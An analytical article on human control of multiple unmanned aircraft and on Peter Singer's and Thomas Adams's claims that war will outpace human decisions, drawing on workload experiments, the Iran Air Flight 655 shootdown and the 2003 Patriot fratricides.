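# Human control of several unmanned aircraft at once, and the claim that war will become too fast for human decisions

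## What it means to pilot, supervise or command an unmanned aircraft

An unmanned aircraft carries no crew, but people still control it to varying degrees. A pilot on the ground may steer it through a data link, an operator may choose its destination and leave the steering to an autopilot, or a commander may give one goal to a whole group of aircraft. In his January 2009 essay *In the Loop?*, drawn from his book *Wired for War*, the political scientist Peter W. Singer asked what would become of the human role in war as such machines grew more capable.

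Singer's essay combines two claims. The first is that people perform badly when they control more than one unmanned aircraft. He wrote that adding a second aircraft halves performance on average, and he quoted doubts about the whole idea from a NATO study. The second claim, taken from the retired US Army colonel Thomas Adams, is that the speed, confusion and information load of war will soon put decisions beyond human capacity.

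Unmanned vehicles reduce the number of people needed only if one operator can look after several, and if operators cannot keep up, armed forces come under pressure to give the machines more authority. Singer described other pressures that do not depend on the number of vehicles. An enemy can cut the link between operator and machine, so officers want a fallback for a robot that has lost contact. Some attacks also leave no time for an operator to react. In his account, each exception to human control makes the next one easier to accept.

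Either claim can be true without the other. One person might comfortably watch a dozen aircraft over a quiet border, where a decision can wait an hour, while a crew with a single aircraft has only seconds to respond to an incoming missile. The link between the claims is also weaker than it looks, because "more authority" can mean many things. Singer's own example was an Army plan for two soldiers to supervise ten ground robots. The robots would have taken on more and more of the work but still needed human permission to fire.

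### The crew of one aircraft

The MQ-1 Predator, the best-known armed unmanned aircraft of that period, was a remotely piloted aircraft, meaning that a person on the ground flew it through a data link. The U.S. Air Force's *RQ-1/MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (Retired)* lists a basic crew of one pilot and one sensor operator. The pilot flew and navigated, monitored the aircraft's systems, handled communications and fired the weapons. The sensor operator pointed the cameras, tracked the target and aimed the laser that guided the missile.

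A third person, the mission intelligence coordinator, works with the pilot and sensor operator. Clausen, in *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities*, an Air Force account of these crews, describes the coordinator as the link to the troops the aircraft supports and says the coordinator also watches for changes in terrain, weather and threats. Imagery analysts at other sites follow the same video. According to McGrogan and Schneider (2011), in *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control*, even the plans for one pilot to fly several Predators kept a separate sensor operator and coordinator for each aircraft, so a pilot flying four aircraft would not have done the work of four crews.

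The pilot of even a single unmanned aircraft has several tasks to do at once. Slides from the Air Force Institute of Technology (AFIT) list two radios, three telephones, an intercom, about six chat windows and seven displays at what appears to be the pilot's station. Workload is the demand that such tasks place on a person's limited attention and time. It depends on both how many tasks there are and which ones coincide. Wickens, Bagnall and colleagues (2011) quantified this for the Predator in *A Cognitive Model of the Control of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*.

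Their model rates each task from 0 to 3 for its demand on each of five capacities: sight, hearing, thought, speech and movement. It then adds a penalty of up to 1 wherever two tasks conflict. Listening while working a control adds 0.4, listening while talking adds 0.8, and watching two widely separated displays adds the full 1.0. In the paper's worked example, a pilot types chat messages while keeping the aircraft steady. The demands of the two tasks sum to 7. If the displays stand apart and each hand does one job, the penalties sum to 2.8. The model multiplies the penalties by 2.83, so that conflict and demand count equally, and adds the result to the demands, for a total of about 15 out of a possible 60.

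Workload peaked when the pilot was manoeuvring into position for a strike, with attention split almost evenly between two displays and somebody talking on the headset about 90 percent of the time. When demands exceed what a pilot can do, the pilot drops a task, and so may experience far less workload than the mission plan prescribes. The workload ratings came from manuals and expert judgement, and Wickens and colleagues had not yet checked the model against pilots in a Predator simulator.

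Current rules for the MQ-9 Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, fit this pattern of long quiet periods and short busy ones. Under the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023), one pilot may operate the aircraft alone in quiet phases above 2,000 feet. A second qualified person must take the other seat for takeoff and landing, flight below 2,000 feet, handovers between ground stations, use of the laser and the final part of an attack. The Reaper can now take off and land automatically, but the second person is still required to watch the approach and call it off if the aircraft strays outside set limits.

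Crews also need situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Drury and Darling spent three days with Predator coordinators at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada and studied tasks that included following a car (*A "Thin-Slicing" Approach to Understanding Cognitive Challenges in Complex Command and Control*, 2007). The crew must keep the car in view and understand why it matters. A good coordinator also considers the time of day, because near the hour of prayer the driver may be heading for a mosque. Anticipating what would come next was difficult partly because the troops who asked for the surveillance often did not explain why they wanted it.

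### Three nested loops of control

A Pentagon roadmap of 2005 called for research into the conditions under which one pilot might control several aircraft at once. In response, *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviewed earlier experiments and set out a scheme for comparing them. It divided the control of an unmanned aircraft into three loops, one inside another. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The middle loop is navigation, which includes following a route, arriving on time, and avoiding threats and closed airspace. The outermost loop is mission management, in which someone reads what the sensors show and decides what to do about it. Checks on the health of the aircraft's systems run alongside all three loops.

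The order matters because the outer loops depend on the inner ones. An aircraft that stalls will not reach its waypoint, so it cannot photograph anything there. A person who must steer has to put steering first, which leaves little attention for the route and the mission. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues blamed numerous Predator crashes on operators who were overloaded or focused on the wrong loop.

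In manual control, a person steers continuously or nearly so. Predator crews did this at takeoff and landing. McCann explains in *It takes a team to fly a Predator* that a separate crew had to be near the runway because the satellite link to the United States added a delay that made landing from there unsafe. In supervisory control, the person sets goals and steps in at intervals while automation flies the aircraft. Air Force Magazine (2002) reported that a Predator in the air followed a programmed path to its station and orbited there, and that the pilot took over when it had to go somewhere else, so the same pilot used both kinds of control in one flight.

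For each experiment, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues recorded the most vehicles that one person controlled effectively, and rated how much the computer did in each loop. Automation ran the innermost loop in every experiment, so the experiments differ in how much the computer did in the other two.

| Navigation | Mission management | Most vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|
| Person, unaided | Person, unaided | 1 |
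| Computer proposes, person approves | Person, unaided | 2 |
| Person, unaided | Computer proposes, person approves | 2 |
| Computer proposes, person approves or can veto | Computer proposes, person approves or picks from several options | 4 to 5 |
| Fully automatic | Computer proposes, person approves or can veto | 8 |
| Fully automatic | Computer proposes, person approves | 12 |
| Computer acts unless person vetoes (air traffic control) | None | 11 |

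One person can control more vehicles as their role moves outward. This trend is more reliable than the numbers themselves, because all the experiments were simulations, the reviewers assigned the automation ratings afterwards, and "effective" control usually meant that an expert observer found it acceptable. The vehicles also differed. The twelve were Tomahawk cruise missiles, which fly fast and do not come back, so the operator has little to do beyond choosing targets. The eight were search munitions that formed a swarm because they coordinated with one another, rather than simply being launched together. No armed force had such munitions in service at the time.

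The table also bears on Singer's argument. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues linked the jump from five vehicles to eight or more with letting the computer act unless the person objects. By their own ratings, though, the operator with twelve missiles still approved each mission decision, and the computer had completely taken over only navigation. A person can therefore control more vehicles by handing over navigation while still making the decisions about targets.

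The number of aircraft one person can handle depends on the choice of loop. In later work with experienced military operators, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, found that one operator could supervise up to 15 aircraft but could manage the missions and cameras of only three. Supervising meant checking that the aircraft were healthy and on course, and even this depended heavily on the display. With a paper checklist and one aircraft on the screen at a time, operators needed five minutes to check each of five aircraft, and said they could not imagine adding a sixth. When Porat and colleagues put all the aircraft on one screen and marked each reading as normal, warning or fault, the time fell to two minutes and remained the same with ten aircraft. Only five operators took part, but the same people doubled their number of aircraft without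 any change in how the aircraft flew.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers also use "loop" to mean the chain of steps that ends in an action, and they describe a person as in, on or out of it. A person in the loop must approve each action. A Predator's missile, for example, stays on its rail until the pilot fires it. A person on the loop can veto an action before it happens, as when software announces a new route and flies it unless the operator objects within a set time. A person out of the loop has no part once the system is running. A pilot is out of the loop when a remotely piloted aircraft loses its data link and follows a stored emergency route, even though the pilot chose the route beforehand.

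A pilot may be out of the loop for steering, on it for navigation and in it for weapons at the same time, so "in the loop" means little unless the function is specified. In weapons policy, the terms concern the selection of targets and the use of force. Human Rights Watch included some on-the-loop weapons among "fully autonomous" ones because supervision can be too limited to count. Human Rights Watch and IHRC (Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic) pointed out in 2013 that the US directive of the time used a different term, "autonomous weapon system", which covered every on-the-loop weapon, however good the supervision.

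A right of veto protects people only if the person holding it uses it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, can affect both people who must approve an action and people who may veto it. In one experiment described in the 2007 review, operators approved or rejected plans for simulated combat aircraft. The plans were usually right, and the operators grew used to accepting them. At the higher levels of automation, they struck more objects that were not targets.

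The question of speed involves a different loop, the OODA loop. John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a military theorist, used it to describe combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A pilot sees another aircraft turn, realizes it is coming around behind, decides to turn sharply left and pulls the stick. The opponent is going through the same cycle, so a pilot who takes too long responds to a situation that no longer exists. Boyd's cycle does not cover how many aircraft a person controls.

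### Too many aircraft, too much information, too little time

An operator can therefore be "overloaded" by too many aircraft, too much to interpret, or too little time, and a remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

Overload caused by the number of vehicles is clearest when each vehicle needs little attention. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan's *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* reports an experiment in which people supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk missiles, which they did not have to steer. Performance and situation awareness dropped markedly at 16, whether new targets appeared every four minutes or every two, so in this case a slower pace did not prevent the drop. Tempo mattered more in another simulation from the 2007 review, in which operators directed unmanned combat aircraft against air defences. They did well at low workload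 regardless of how much the computer helped, and worse at high workload.

Information can overload a person working with only one aircraft. The coordinators at Nellis each sat before three computer displays, with Predator video on the wall above. They told Drury and Darling that nobody can look at several windows at once. Their rule was to keep up with the customer's chat even if they missed some of the video, because it could be replayed and other people were also watching it. Before looking away, they would say "head down" so that a colleague kept watching. A better autopilot would not have helped, since none of this work was flying. More people can help, and the Air Force used them. Clausen mentions analysts who zoom in to distinguish a woman holding a child from a man holding a gun.

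Adding people helps little when there is too little time for anyone to decide. Singer's example was a system in Iraq and Afghanistan that shot down rockets and mortar rounds without a human command, because a person could not react before they landed. Even when an operator has only one easily identified rocket to deal with, someone has to make the decision before the rocket is launched, through the rules they give the machine.

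## Automatic air defence and the forecast that people would stop directing war, 1988 to 2003

The US Navy had machines that could fire under preset rules long before the Army used such machines against mortar rounds. Its Aegis system, introduced in the 1980s, combines radar, computers and missiles to defend ships against aircraft and missiles. Singer lists four modes, each leaving the crew less to do than the one before.

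| Mode | What Aegis does | What the crew still does |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Helps the crew judge targets | Decides, with the system's help, when to shoot and at what |
| Automatic special | Works out how to attack the targets | Sets the priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and can override |
| Automatic | Runs the defence without the crew | Receives the data and can override |
| Casualty | Does whatever it calculates will best keep the ship from being hit | Can override |

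In semi-automatic mode, people are in the loop for firing. In the other three modes they are on the loop at best, because once an attack begins they can only override. Singer argued that the power to override means little in practice, since crews defer to the computer. But his main example comes from a ship in semi-automatic mode, where the crew still decided whether to fire.

### The seven minutes of Iran Air Flight 655

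On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery were firing on Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. An Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and fighters, and headed for Dubai on a path towards the two ships. Vincennes fired two missiles at it and killed all 290 people aboard, 66 of them children.

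The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry and comments by two superiors who reviewed it, General George Crist of Central Command and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The investigators took a timeline from the ship's data tapes and fitted the crew's testimony to it.

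| Greenwich Mean Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:47:00 | Vincennes detects the airliner. |
| The next few minutes | A sailor reads a military identification code, once, and announces an F-14 fighter. |
| About 06:50 | Captain Will Rogers learns of a possible incoming threat. |
| Aircraft at 20 miles | An officer asks to fire. Rogers waits. |
| 06:53:45 | The aircraft is about 15 miles away. Reports of its altitude are still correct. |
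| The next 20 seconds | Another sailor begins to report that the aircraft is descending. |
| 06:54:05 | Rogers gives the order to fire. |
| Shortly afterwards | The missiles leave the ship. The airliner is nine miles away, above 13,000 feet and climbing. |

During those minutes Rogers was also fighting at least two groups of boats with one of his two guns out of action, and at one point the ship heeled over in a full-rudder turn at 30 knots. The boats had already shot at his helicopter. An Iranian patrol plane about 60 miles away was well placed to guide an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of an unusual assault around the Fourth of July, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. The approaching aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings.

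### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

In Singer's account, Aegis marked the airliner with a symbol that made it look like an F-14. The crew trusted the symbol over data showing otherwise, and none of the 18 people on the command team challenged it. This would be a clear case of automation bias, but the US Department of Defense inquiry found a different sequence of errors, most of which began with people.

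The F-14 label came from the sailor responsible for identification. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio query with a coded reply. Airliners normally send Mode III replies, while Mode II replies come from military aircraft. The sailor saw a Mode II code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He had set his equipment to listen for replies from the area around Bandar Abbas, and it would not follow the moving aircraft unless he adjusted it by hand. Crist thought the code plausibly came from a military aircraft still on the ground, since unusual air conditions that day could carry radio signals a long way. The ship's main radar system recorded only the airliner's Mode III reply.

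After the sailor announced an F-14, the crew entered that identification into Aegis. Crist wrote that this made it "a positive, authoritative identification". Anyone who then read "F-14" on a display was reading a colleague's mistake presented as computer data, and this is the part of Singer's explanation that the evidence supports. Crowe stressed that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. The earlier label, "unknown assumed enemy", also came from the crew, because standing orders for the Gulf told crews to apply it to every track that originated in Iran.

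Some of the crew questioned the identification, and one officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the anti-air warfare coordinator had a sailor check the published flight schedule. The sailor found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and Flight 655 was late.

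The altitude reports are even harder to explain by trust in a computer. The tapes show that the aircraft was climbing steadily. One sailor's console would have displayed the climb, but he reported that the aircraft was losing 1,000 feet per mile, and towards the end he was shouting. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats had the correct altitude on his own console, but passed the report on without looking. He later said of his shipmates, "I had no reason to doubt them."

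A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist examined why the crew's memories differed from the tapes. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening reject data that do not fit. The sailor was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, and an attacking F-14 would be expected to dive. Automation bias would have led him to accept the correct reading on his console.

The equipment did make the mistake harder to catch. The large screens in front of the captain showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, but not its altitude in real time. Rogers was also using his screen to follow the boats, so he depended on what people told him about the aircraft. Crowe recommended adding an indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and separating crucial information from the rest. *The Vicennes incident* explores another possibility, that the track numbers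 the computer assigned to Flight 655 and another aircraft were swapped. A sailor using the wrong number could have read the other aircraft's altitude correctly and taken it for Flight 655's.

The Navy had an interest in clearing its system. Time's *blaming men not machines* reported that senior officers had feared, before the findings came out, that the disaster would discredit Aegis, and that specialists from the Aegis programme office helped to analyse the tapes. But the central finding has other support. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]* notes that data and testimony from another American warship, USS Sides, matched the flight path and the Mode III reply.

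### Too little time, bad information or misplaced trust

Crowe and Crist disagreed about how much the mistakes mattered. Crowe thought the F-14 label made little difference, because Rogers would have had to treat any unidentified aircraft from Bandar Abbas as hostile. He also doubted that the altitude was conclusive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack within the next nine miles. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. If Crowe was right, the main causes were a rule that presumed hostility and too little time to disprove it. Lack of time is a weaker excuse if Crist was right, because the decision then depended on a false report that a glance at the console would have corrected.

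The crew of Sides had the same few minutes to decide. The Iran Chamber Society says they judged the aircraft non-hostile and turned their attention elsewhere seconds before Vincennes fired. The comparison is imperfect, because Crowe places Vincennes and Montgomery in the gun battle, but not Sides. It still suggests that a less occupied crew had enough time to judge the aircraft correctly.

The crew of the Vincennes also repeated the false report of a descent to headquarters after the engagement, when nobody had to decide within seconds. Crowe initially told the public that the plane had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour. The inquiry found that it was climbing at between 400 and 475, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Time pressure had prevented checks before the launch, but it cannot explain why the error persisted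 afterwards.

Singer also wrote that the crew had only a veto, and that they could fire without asking senior officers because the Navy trusted Aegis so much. The US Department of Defense inquiry supports neither point. Rogers asked for and received permission to engage the aircraft if it ignored his warnings. He held fire at 20 miles because he lacked electronic evidence of an attack, and later gave the order himself. He was in the loop throughout, but he was mistaken about what he was shooting at.

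The Patriot shootings of 2003 fit Singer's argument better. During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. By his account, the Patriot systems wrongly classified the aircraft as Iraqi rockets, and the crews had only a few seconds to decide. The crews could have stopped the systems but did not. He concluded that they were unwilling to overrule what they saw as the computer's better judgement.

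Even here, trust in the computer is hard to separate from lack of time. A crew that believes a rocket is coming may be unable to check the classification in a few seconds, and a sceptical crew might fire too. Automation bias would be clearer if the crew had both time and independent information and still accepted the computer's answer. The Patriot cases do show that a veto offers little protection when the person holding it has only the machine's own output to judge by. More reliable classification might have helped where a better veto button would not, and so might a rule that kept the batteries from firing where friendly aircraft were expected.

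People have even less opportunity to intervene with C-RAM, the defence against rockets and mortar rounds that Singer described. It uses a land-based version of the Navy's Phalanx, a 20-millimetre gun that finds, tracks and engages targets automatically. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2014 that land-based Phalanx guns in Iraq had recorded more than 100 intercepts by 2010. It also found that most people in the debate were more willing to accept automatic weapons when used to defend a fixed base or a ship.

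That acceptance makes sense for a mortar round, which carries nobody, but the Patriot systems also classified their targets as rockets. Automatic fire is therefore safest where nothing else in the sky is likely to be mistaken for a shell, and much less safe where friendly or civilian aircraft fly. A commander can consider this risk before switching the weapon on, even though no gunner could do so after a launch.

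### How Adams arrived at his forecast

Singer used a forecast by Thomas Adams to extend these cases to war as a whole. Adams had specialised in military intelligence and held a doctorate in political science. Singer calls him a retired colonel, but *About the Contributors* gives his rank as lieutenant colonel. Adams developed his ideas about technology and control over several years in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College, and his conclusions changed in that time.

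In *Radical Destabilizing Effects of New Technologies*, Adams (1998) worried mainly that computing, biotechnology and machines smaller than a cell would spread power to criminals, insurgents and hobbyists as well as to states. His most striking example of an unexpected result was the stock market crash of 1987, which he attributed to computer-driven trading. The example implied that fast automated systems can produce an outcome nobody chose, but he did not yet use it to argue that people would stop making military decisions.

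Two years later, in *The Real Military Revolution*, Adams (2000) predicted that the Army's plan to connect individual soldiers to a shared computer network would flood even platoon and company commanders with data. A single squad might have its own flying and crawling robots sending back dozens or perhaps hundreds of streams of information. Response times would be too short for requests to travel up and down the chain of command. Central control would become difficult or impossible, so squads and individual soldiers would have to decide for themselves.

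He supported this with Craig Reynolds's computer simulation of flocking birds. Each simulated bird followed three rules: keep clear of others, match the speed and direction of those nearby, and head for the centre of the local group. The birds formed a flock and flowed around obstacles without a leader. Adams took this as evidence that soldiers with good information could also organise themselves. Because of speed and data overload, he predicted in 2000 that decisions would move from senior to junior people.

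In his next article, *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, Adams (2001) predicted that war would leave "human space", Robert Bunker's term for the part of the battlefield that human senses can perceive. He gave Phalanx as one example of a weapon that could already search for, evaluate and attack a target by itself. That December, in an *Aviation Week* report that I. M. Esperto (2001) copied to a pilots' forum, Paul Mann presented Adams's analysis alongside a speech in which President George W. Bush predicted a larger role for unmanned vehicles.

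### The argument step by step

The passages quoted by Singer and in I. M. Esperto's copy of the article support the following reconstruction of the 2001 argument:

1. New weapons will act too fast for people to analyse a situation and respond.
2. The weapons will be too small and too numerous for people to direct.
3. Together they will create an environment too complex for people to direct.
4. Automated information systems will produce more data than people can absorb.
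5. Computers will become able to find and analyse targets, select munitions and decide on attacks.
6. People will therefore be left as supervisors who step in only if the system malfunctions.

Speed is the only premise that directly concerns reaction time, though small size can matter too, because a small weapon may be detected late. Numbers, complexity and data overload are problems of volume, which better displays or more staff can sometimes relieve while people still make the decisions.

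The premise about speed holds for mortar rounds, and on Singer's account it held for the Patriot crews. It does not hold for every fast weapon, because the time available also depends on distance. Roughly, it is the distance the threat covers between detection and the point where the crew must fire, divided by its speed. If an aircraft closes at six miles a minute and the crew must fire before it comes within ten miles, they have five minutes if they detect it at 40 miles and half an hour if they detect it at 190. Longer-range sensors can therefore give people more time, which Crowe listed among the main advantages of Aegis. Vincennes lost much of that advantage by operating close to an Iranian airfield.

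The Tomahawk operators described earlier handled 12 missiles by leaving navigation to the computer. This weakens the premise about numbers, which assumes that someone must direct each weapon separately. Reynolds's simulated birds also moved as a group without anyone steering them. The simulation shows how a commander might avoid steering hundreds of aircraft, but not who would decide what they attack, because nothing in it chose a target.

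Complexity and data overload were problems aboard Vincennes, where Rogers was following boats, aircraft, a damaged gun and several voices at once. But the fact he was missing was a single number already on a console, and Crowe's remedy was to put it where the captain could see it. Overload of this kind may call for a computer that selects and arranges information, but that does not mean the computer should also decide whether to fire.

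The argument therefore depends heavily on the fifth premise, about what computers will be able to do. The first four premises give reason to think that headquarters may lose control, as Adams had argued in 2000, but they do not establish whether soldiers or machines will gain it.

To argue that machines would take over decisions, Adams pointed out that computers were nowhere near their theoretical limits. He also said that the difference between a machine that helps with an attack decision and one that makes it "is a matter of programming" (quoted from I. M. Esperto's copy). This is true in a narrow sense, since a programmer can remove the step that asks for permission. But removing it does not improve the machine's decisions, and the Patriot misclassifications show how dangerous bad decisions can be. Armed forces also have to choose to remove it, and by 2014 they had been slower to do so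 than Adams expected. He had cited a Senate committee's goal that a third of deep-strike aircraft should be unmanned within ten years. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2014 that people still remotely operated all the US military's unmanned systems, which became truly automatic only briefly, for instance when they lost their data link.

The fail-safe supervisor that Adams described has to notice that the machine has gone wrong, understand the situation and act before harm is done. If combat is too fast and complex for people to direct, it will often be too fast and complex for them to supervise in this way. The Patriot crews had roughly this job, and they did not stop either launch. An armed force that accepts Adams's premises should rely less on last-second supervision and more on testing, limits on where a weapon may fire, and the option to leave it switched off.

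Adams thought the change was probably unavoidable, but human limits alone do not make it unavoidable, since armed forces could choose not to build weapons they cannot direct. In later versions of the argument, they might build them anyway because an enemy could automate first.

His conclusion is most convincing for gunners. In one passage quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, he suggests that future generations may see "tactical warfare" as the proper business of machines, a narrower claim than that people will stop directing war. Commanders make many of their decisions over days or months. In the Gulf, senior officers had time to decide whether to send an Aegis cruiser into the Strait of Hormuz, how to warn airlines, and whether crews should presume that every aircraft coming from Iran was an enemy. Crist ordered that last rule corrected a month after it had helped to get an airliner labelled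 "assumed enemy".

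## One pilot with two or four aircraft, 2002 to 2011

In the early 2000s the US armed forces wanted to fly more unmanned aircraft than they had crews for. The Army used two operators for each of its Hunter and Shadow reconnaissance aircraft, and hoped to have one operator fly two or more. There was an encouraging precedent in civil aviation from the 1980s, when Boeing convinced the US aviation authorities that, with suitable automation, two people could fly a large airliner instead of three without any increase in workload. The Army funded simulator experiments at the University of Illinois on whether one pilot could manage several unmanned aircraft.

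### One aircraft and three tasks

The first experiment used a single aircraft, because operating even one involved several tasks at once. For *Workload Demands of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Supervision and Control*, Wickens and Dixon (2002) had 18 student pilots each fly three missions of 50 to 70 minutes. The flying was simple because speed and altitude stayed fixed, no wind pushed the aircraft off course, and the pilot steered by twisting a joystick left or right.

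Each mission had ten legs, and each leg ended at a building with tanks or helicopters beside it. The pilot had to fly there, circle the building, zoom in with the camera and answer a question, such as how many tanks there were and on which side. On the way, the pilot searched the camera picture for a camouflaged bunker so small that people could generally see it only by looking straight at it. The pilot also watched four gauges. Eight times in each mission, a gauge drifted into the red for about 30 seconds, and the pilot had to report which system had failed and where the aircraft was.

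The pilots flew one mission in each of three conditions. In the baseline, they steered by hand and read everything from the screen. In the second condition, a voice gave the instructions and an alarm sounded when a gauge went into the red, but the pilots still steered by hand. In the third, they typed in the coordinates of the next target and the aircraft flew there by itself, but they again read the instructions and gauges from the screen.

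Automated navigation made the largest difference to the search. Pilots found fewer than half of the bunkers in the baseline (Wickens and Dixon give figures between 42 and 47 percent) and 90 percent when the aircraft flew itself. Part of this gain was an artefact of the design, because every bunker lay on the straight line between two targets. The autopilot never left that line, but pilots who steered by hand drifted so far from it that 28 percent of the bunkers never appeared on their screens. They found only about 66 percent of the bunkers that did appear. The remaining gain, from about 66 to 90 percent, came from freeing the pilot's attention with an autopilot that never failed.

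The alarms helped mainly with the gauges. Pilots could listen for a failure while looking at the map or the camera picture, so they caught more failures and dealt with them sooner. The alarms helped pilots find bunkers only when a gauge failed just before a bunker came into view. In the baseline, such failures cut bunker detection from 50 percent to 17 percent. With an alarm, pilots finished with the gauge five or six seconds earlier and returned to the camera picture in time to see more of the bunkers.

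Neither aid helped while the pilot was zoomed in on a target. Keeping the target in view, counting vehicles and working out compass directions took so much concentration that an alarm no longer helped pilots detect failures. In the baseline, pilots caught 85 percent of failures during ordinary flight and 72 percent of those that occurred while they were inspecting a bunker. When a failure and an inspection coincided, switching between the two jobs took pilots at least as long as doing one after the other would have.

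Wickens and Dixon connected these results with cognitive tunnelling, in which a person focuses on one task for so long that they neglect others, even important ones. They could not tell whether the pilots had failed to notice the alarm or had heard it and decided to finish the inspection first. A louder alarm might help if the pilots had missed it, but not if they had chosen to wait.

The pilots were students with 10 to 12 minutes of practice, and an experienced crew might do better. Longer missions might be harder. Steering error in the baseline rose by 61 percent between the first five legs and the last five, perhaps because the pilots were tired or had begun to favour the gauges and the search over steering.

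### Why two tasks interfere

The experiment also tested competing theories of attention. *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* (Wickens, Dixon and Chang, 2003) explains the difference with the example of a pilot who needs 20 seconds to adjust the throttle and 10 seconds to bank the aircraft. According to strict single-channel theory, people work on one task at a time, so the two tasks together take 30 seconds. Resource theories treat attention as a limited supply that a person can divide, so if adjusting the throttle needs little attention, the pilot can bank at the same time and finish both tasks in about 20 seconds.

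Resource theories come in two forms. In single-resource theory, only total demand matters, and performance falls once it exceeds a person's capacity. In multiple-resource theory, the kind of demand also matters, because people have partly separate capacities for seeing and hearing, for spatial and verbal thinking, and for perceiving and responding. For example, driving while listening to the news is easier than driving while reading it.

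The results from 2002 fit different theories at different moments. Pilots could listen for a gauge failure while searching the ground, as multiple-resource theory predicts. During an inspection they behaved more as single-channel theory predicts, and replacing the visual warning with a sound made no difference. Some single-channel behaviour was unavoidable, because a person can read small text or spot a faint bunker only with the centre of the eye, which points at one place at a time.

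Earlier experiments had found tunnelling in work unrelated to aircraft. Wickens and colleagues describe one by Moray and Rotenberg in which people monitored four simulated heating and water systems. When a second system failed 75 seconds after the first, they took much longer to notice it. Kerstholt and others later gave people a way to stabilise one faulty system temporarily while they dealt with another. Most never used it, though a few handled the faults almost ideally.

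Tunnelling on one aircraft is a particular danger for a pilot with several, because average workload can look comfortable while it happens. A quiet aircraft needs little attention, and the pilot may check it often enough all afternoon, but it may go unwatched for minutes if another aircraft finds something worth inspecting.

### Adding more aircraft

Wickens and colleagues found very little research on people who look after several copies of the same complex system. Their experiment repeated the three tasks and three conditions of 2002 with one aircraft and with two, and each aircraft had its own screen. They also offered small cash prizes to the best pilots to find out whether extra effort would reduce tunnelling. The number of pilots is uncertain because it is 24 in the abstract and 36 in the methods section.

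The theories made different predictions about adding a second aircraft. Under strict single-channel theory, the losses should double, because two aircraft take up twice as much of the pilot's time. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman's version of single-resource theory implied that steering by hand would hurt performance much more with two aircraft than with one, because people find it harder to increase their effort as demand grows.

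Wickens and colleagues quantified single-resource theory by scoring the demand of each task and adding the scores of tasks done at the same time. When a pilot is cruising with one aircraft, following the route scores 1.0, searching the ground 0.7 and watching the gauges 0.3, for a total of 2.0. Inspecting a bunker scores 2.0, and watching the gauges brings the total to 2.3. If a gauge fails during the inspection, reporting it scores 1.3, which replaces the 0.3 for watching the gauges and raises the total to 3.3.

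On this scale, an inspection is only slightly harder than cruising, yet it was during inspections that the alarms stopped helping in 2002. A simple sum doesn't account for whether a person can do two tasks at once, which may matter more than the total when a second aircraft needs attention.

The pilots did worse at all three tasks with two aircraft than with one, though by different amounts. Both aids improved performance and reduced the loss from adding a second aircraft. The alarms in particular let pilots do a good deal in parallel. No single theory explained all the results, and Wickens and colleagues concluded that a valid model would have to combine parts of all three.

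In a 2002 experiment, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had operators control one, two or four simulated aircraft, and varied how much authority the computer had. In one mode operators did everything themselves. In another the computer proposed an action and waited for approval, and in a third it acted unless the operator objected in time. Operators did better when the computer waited for approval than when they had only a veto. Giving the computer more authority therefore does not always help a person handle more aircraft, even when it leaves the person less to do.

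People who only monitor aircraft can handle more of them, but they also have a limit. Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre had 24 people at the US Air Force Academy monitor three and five simulated aircraft, and found a significant deterioration with five.

### The 50 percent loss and the NATO verdict

These experiments support Singer's general point that operators perform worse when they control a second aircraft. His two specific pieces of evidence are harder to assess. The study behind his figure, an average loss of 50 percent with two aircraft, is unidentified, so it is unclear what the operators had to do, how much of the flying was automatic, or how performance was measured. The Illinois experiment with two aircraft is an obvious candidate, but Wickens and colleagues summarised its results as losses of different sizes in three tasks, without an overall average.

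The missing details affect what the figure means. Suppose a pilot with one aircraft finds eight targets out of ten. With two aircraft, a halving could mean four out of ten for each, or eight in all. The armed forces would then have paid for a second aircraft and covered twice the area without finding any more targets. If the pilot found only four targets in total, the second aircraft would have made the result worse. If only a minor task suffered, such as watching the gauges, the second aircraft might still be worthwhile.

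The figure would also depend on the automation. In the 2002 experiment, pilots with only one aircraft found about half as many bunkers when they steered by hand as when the autopilot steered, partly because they drifted off course. The loss was as large as Singer's, even without a second aircraft. A commander cannot use such a percentage to decide how many aircraft to give each pilot without also knowing the task, the automation and the level of performance the mission requires.

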